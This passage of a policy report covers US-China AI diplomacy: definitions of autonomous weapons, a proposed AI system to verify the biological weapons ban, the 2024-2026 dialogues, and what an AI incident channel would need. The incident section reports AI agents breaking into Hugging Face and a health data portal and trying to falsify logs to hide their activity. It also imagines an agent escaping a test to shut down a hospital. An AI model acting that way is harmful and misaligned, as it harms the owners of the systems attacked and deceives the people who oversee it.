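- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets
- the ability to learn from its surroundings and develop beyond what humans expected

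In a second paper, in 2022, they called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and proposed banning them. Other autonomous weapons would be "acceptable" if they remained under human control and complied with the laws of war.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area, detects a radar signal and dives into the source without human approval. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features in the Chinese definition, since it might attack their own soldiers and they could not switch it off. A ban limited to such weapons would require China to give up almost nothing.

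Supporters of the narrow approach can say that a small ban the major powers accept is better than a large one they ignore. China had also offered in 2018 to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But advanced militaries are working on weapons that find their own targets and still have an off switch, and China's proposed ban would not cover these.

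The American alternative is a set of principles that governments adopt voluntarily. In 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 countries, but not China, had endorsed by the end of 2024. Its endorsers promised, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, to train the people who use it and to make sure they can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Governments can adopt these promises quickly and update them easily, but they can also easily abandon them, and a rival has no way to see whether anyone is keeping them.

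In February, the Trump administration refused to sign the text at A Coruña, Spain, but endorsed the New Delhi declaration later that month. Its preference for voluntary principles does not explain the refusal, because the A Coruña text was voluntary too. The reason may be that the A Coruña text was about how armies behave, while the New Delhi declaration was about access, skills and science. That month the Pentagon was also pressing Anthropic to drop its exception for weapons that attack without human involvement.

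### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped the UN would play a constructive role. This was his most ambitious proposal for international cooperation on AI that year.

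The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Governments negotiated a protocol in the 1990s that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence programmes. China has long called for a binding verification system, and Trump moved towards that position, at least in principle.

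He did not explain how the system would work. An AI system could compare what a government declares each year with its scientists' publications, its purchases of equipment, and satellite images of its laboratories, and flag any discrepancies. It could also search the genetic sequence of an unusual virus for signs that someone had engineered it.

Weapons laboratories are hard to identify because they use much of the same equipment as vaccine laboratories. Suppose such a system checked 10,000 laboratories, one of which was making weapons, and that it always caught a real case but wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones. It would flag about 101 laboratories, 100 of them innocent. Somebody would then have to visit them, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do so without the host's consent. AI could help target inspections, but it could not replace them.

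The condition that "everyone can trust" the system is even harder to meet. Beijing would be unlikely to accept accusations based on a model trained by an American company, just as Washington would not accept accusations based on DeepSeek's. A shared system would need data and methods that both sides could examine. That would require close technical cooperation on biology, a field in which both governments say they fear the misuse of AI.

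### From Geneva to Busan

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials from the White House and the State Department raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China). The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, complained about American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the UN to be the main channel for governance. The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint statement.

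Biden and Xi achieved more than their officials had. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this publicly. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar sentence, so it seems to have objected to something other than the principle, such as the rest of the text or the forum. The understanding covers the decision to launch but not AI that analyses radar data or recommends targets. That gap matters because, as Petrov's case shows, a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening.

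Trump and Xi said little about AI safety in public when they met in Busan in October 2025. Xi named AI as one of several subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, alongside telecoms fraud and infectious disease, while Trump talked to reporters about chips.

### The talks of 2026

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. This can give both sides a reason to keep talking even when neither expects to agree on much.

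The officials in charge had changed since Geneva. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade talks, in New York to discuss trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two men led the dialogue themselves, according to China National Radio's *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (2026).

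The arrangement helps because Bessent and He have regular contact and can get decisions from their presidents. But it puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and rare earths, and both governments have already traded security measures for commercial ones. If one side were angry about tariffs, it could suspend the safety talks as well.

The presidents met in Washington a few days later. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyber-attacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). The White House did not say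 which agencies would run the channel. It also did not give a starting date or define an incident, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

### Human control, according to Bessent

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

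Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow. A rule about "any military decisions" might forbid these guns, while a rule about "major" operations would allow them, along with a drone that picks out and destroys a single lorry. The narrower rule is close to what any government would do anyway, since presidents do not normally let software decide whether to start a war.

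The leaders put neither version in writing, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Chinese officials had been saying this since 2023, and the remark does not mention armed forces. The only detailed public account of what Xi accepted therefore comes from the US treasury secretary. It may be accurate, but Beijing could deny it without contradicting anything it has published.

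Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone had defined which decisions humans must make. American commanders face the same problem, and requiring humans to be "involved" does not solve it, because an officer who approves a hundred suggested targets an hour has 36 seconds for each.

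A week after Shenzhen, China agreed to a written statement about military AI with the Netherlands rather than the United States. The Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers supported multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026). China had not signed at the A Coruña summit, part of a series that the Dutch helped to found. Supporting international rules in general commits a government to less than signing particular ones. The Trump administration would probably have refused even the general statement because it mentioned the UN.

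### Two names for one dialogue

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technologies under discussion. The Chinese foreign ministry called the same outcome the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two accounts were otherwise similar, and both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and talk again in November.

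Trump had told his agencies to use the new term "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the difference between the American and Chinese names for the planned talks is mainly one of branding. Outside government, the word usually means a future AI far more capable than people in almost every field. If Washington meant that, the two sides would be planning to discuss different things, a hypothetical machine and existing products. The American name suits a president who wants to present the technology as his own achievement, while the Chinese name continues the "intergovernmental dialogue on AI", as Beijing called the 2024 Geneva meeting.

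The names matter more as evidence of how the two governments record their agreements. Each published its own list of outcomes, and the lists differ on whether Xi accepted the American term. That difference is harmless in a title, but a similar one in the definition of an incident would be dangerous, because two officials on a telephone line would need to work from the same text.

Beijing also wanted to avoid seeming to have given up on the UN. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether a two-country mechanism was closer to the American model of AI governance and marked a change in China's position. He answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) and Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges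 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two positions are compatible, as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear limits with each other while belonging to wider treaties. But he did not say whether the dialogue would be sufficient.

### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The meeting produced the understanding about military decisions, but no published agenda for the talks or rules for the incident channel.

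The officials' session was supposed to follow. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and said both governments had confirmed it. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published three days earlier, still described the dialogue as due in November. By the first days of December, neither government appears to have announced that the session had taken place. It may have happened privately, or they may have postponed it. The Taiwanese report says the two sides had agreed in September only to meet in the fourth quarter, so a December session would fit that agreement but be late by the White House's account.

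Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. The meeting would give them another chance to announce something.

### What would make an incident channel work?

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, and recent events suggest that the two governments need one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted by The Straits Times).

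If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers in Chengdu, several things would have to go right for a warning to reach Beijing in time.

1. The company would have to notice. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July on Hugging Face, a week after it ended.
2. The company would have to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). California has such a law, but it allows 15 days for most incidents and sets a 24-hour limit only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
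3. Officials would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm and gave a hospital shutdown as an example. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought that anything affecting nuclear command should go quickly to the two leaders.
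4. Someone with technical knowledge would have to answer at the other end. Triolo suggested dedicated staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions. On the American side that would probably mean CAISSI, which has had no permanent leader, and on the Chinese side there is no single equivalent.
5. Beijing would have to believe the explanation.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. Washington could support its account with the agent's logs, which would show what the agent had been told to do. But the logs might also reveal how a secret model works or which weaknesses the agent had exploited. Nor are logs always reliable, since the agents at Hugging Face had tried to falsify them to hide their activity. Triolo thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected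 sensitive information. The two governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange, such as the time of the incident, the systems affected and the steps the company had taken to stop the agent.

Bessent's restriction to attacks by non-state groups creates another difficulty. Washington would count the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025 as an attack by a state, while Beijing would say no state was involved. The two governments would need a way to report the technical facts without first agreeing on who was responsible.

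Chinese commentators want more than a telephone line. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should define a "major risk", set deadlines for reporting and settle what happens when a government fails to report. It also wanted the discussion to include more countries, which the Trump administration has resisted. Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Both governments mostly rely on companies to volunteer for tests of extreme risks. They could compare test methods now, but a shared requirement would mean that each government had to make testing mandatory at home. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

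Other experts expected little beyond a channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States does not want to give up its advantage and China does not want to accept limits before it has caught up. Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

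The US and Chinese militaries already have ways of contacting each other, with mixed results. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call from the defence secretary. Contacts have improved since. Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai two weeks later to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries have also been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because Trump administration officials disagree about it.
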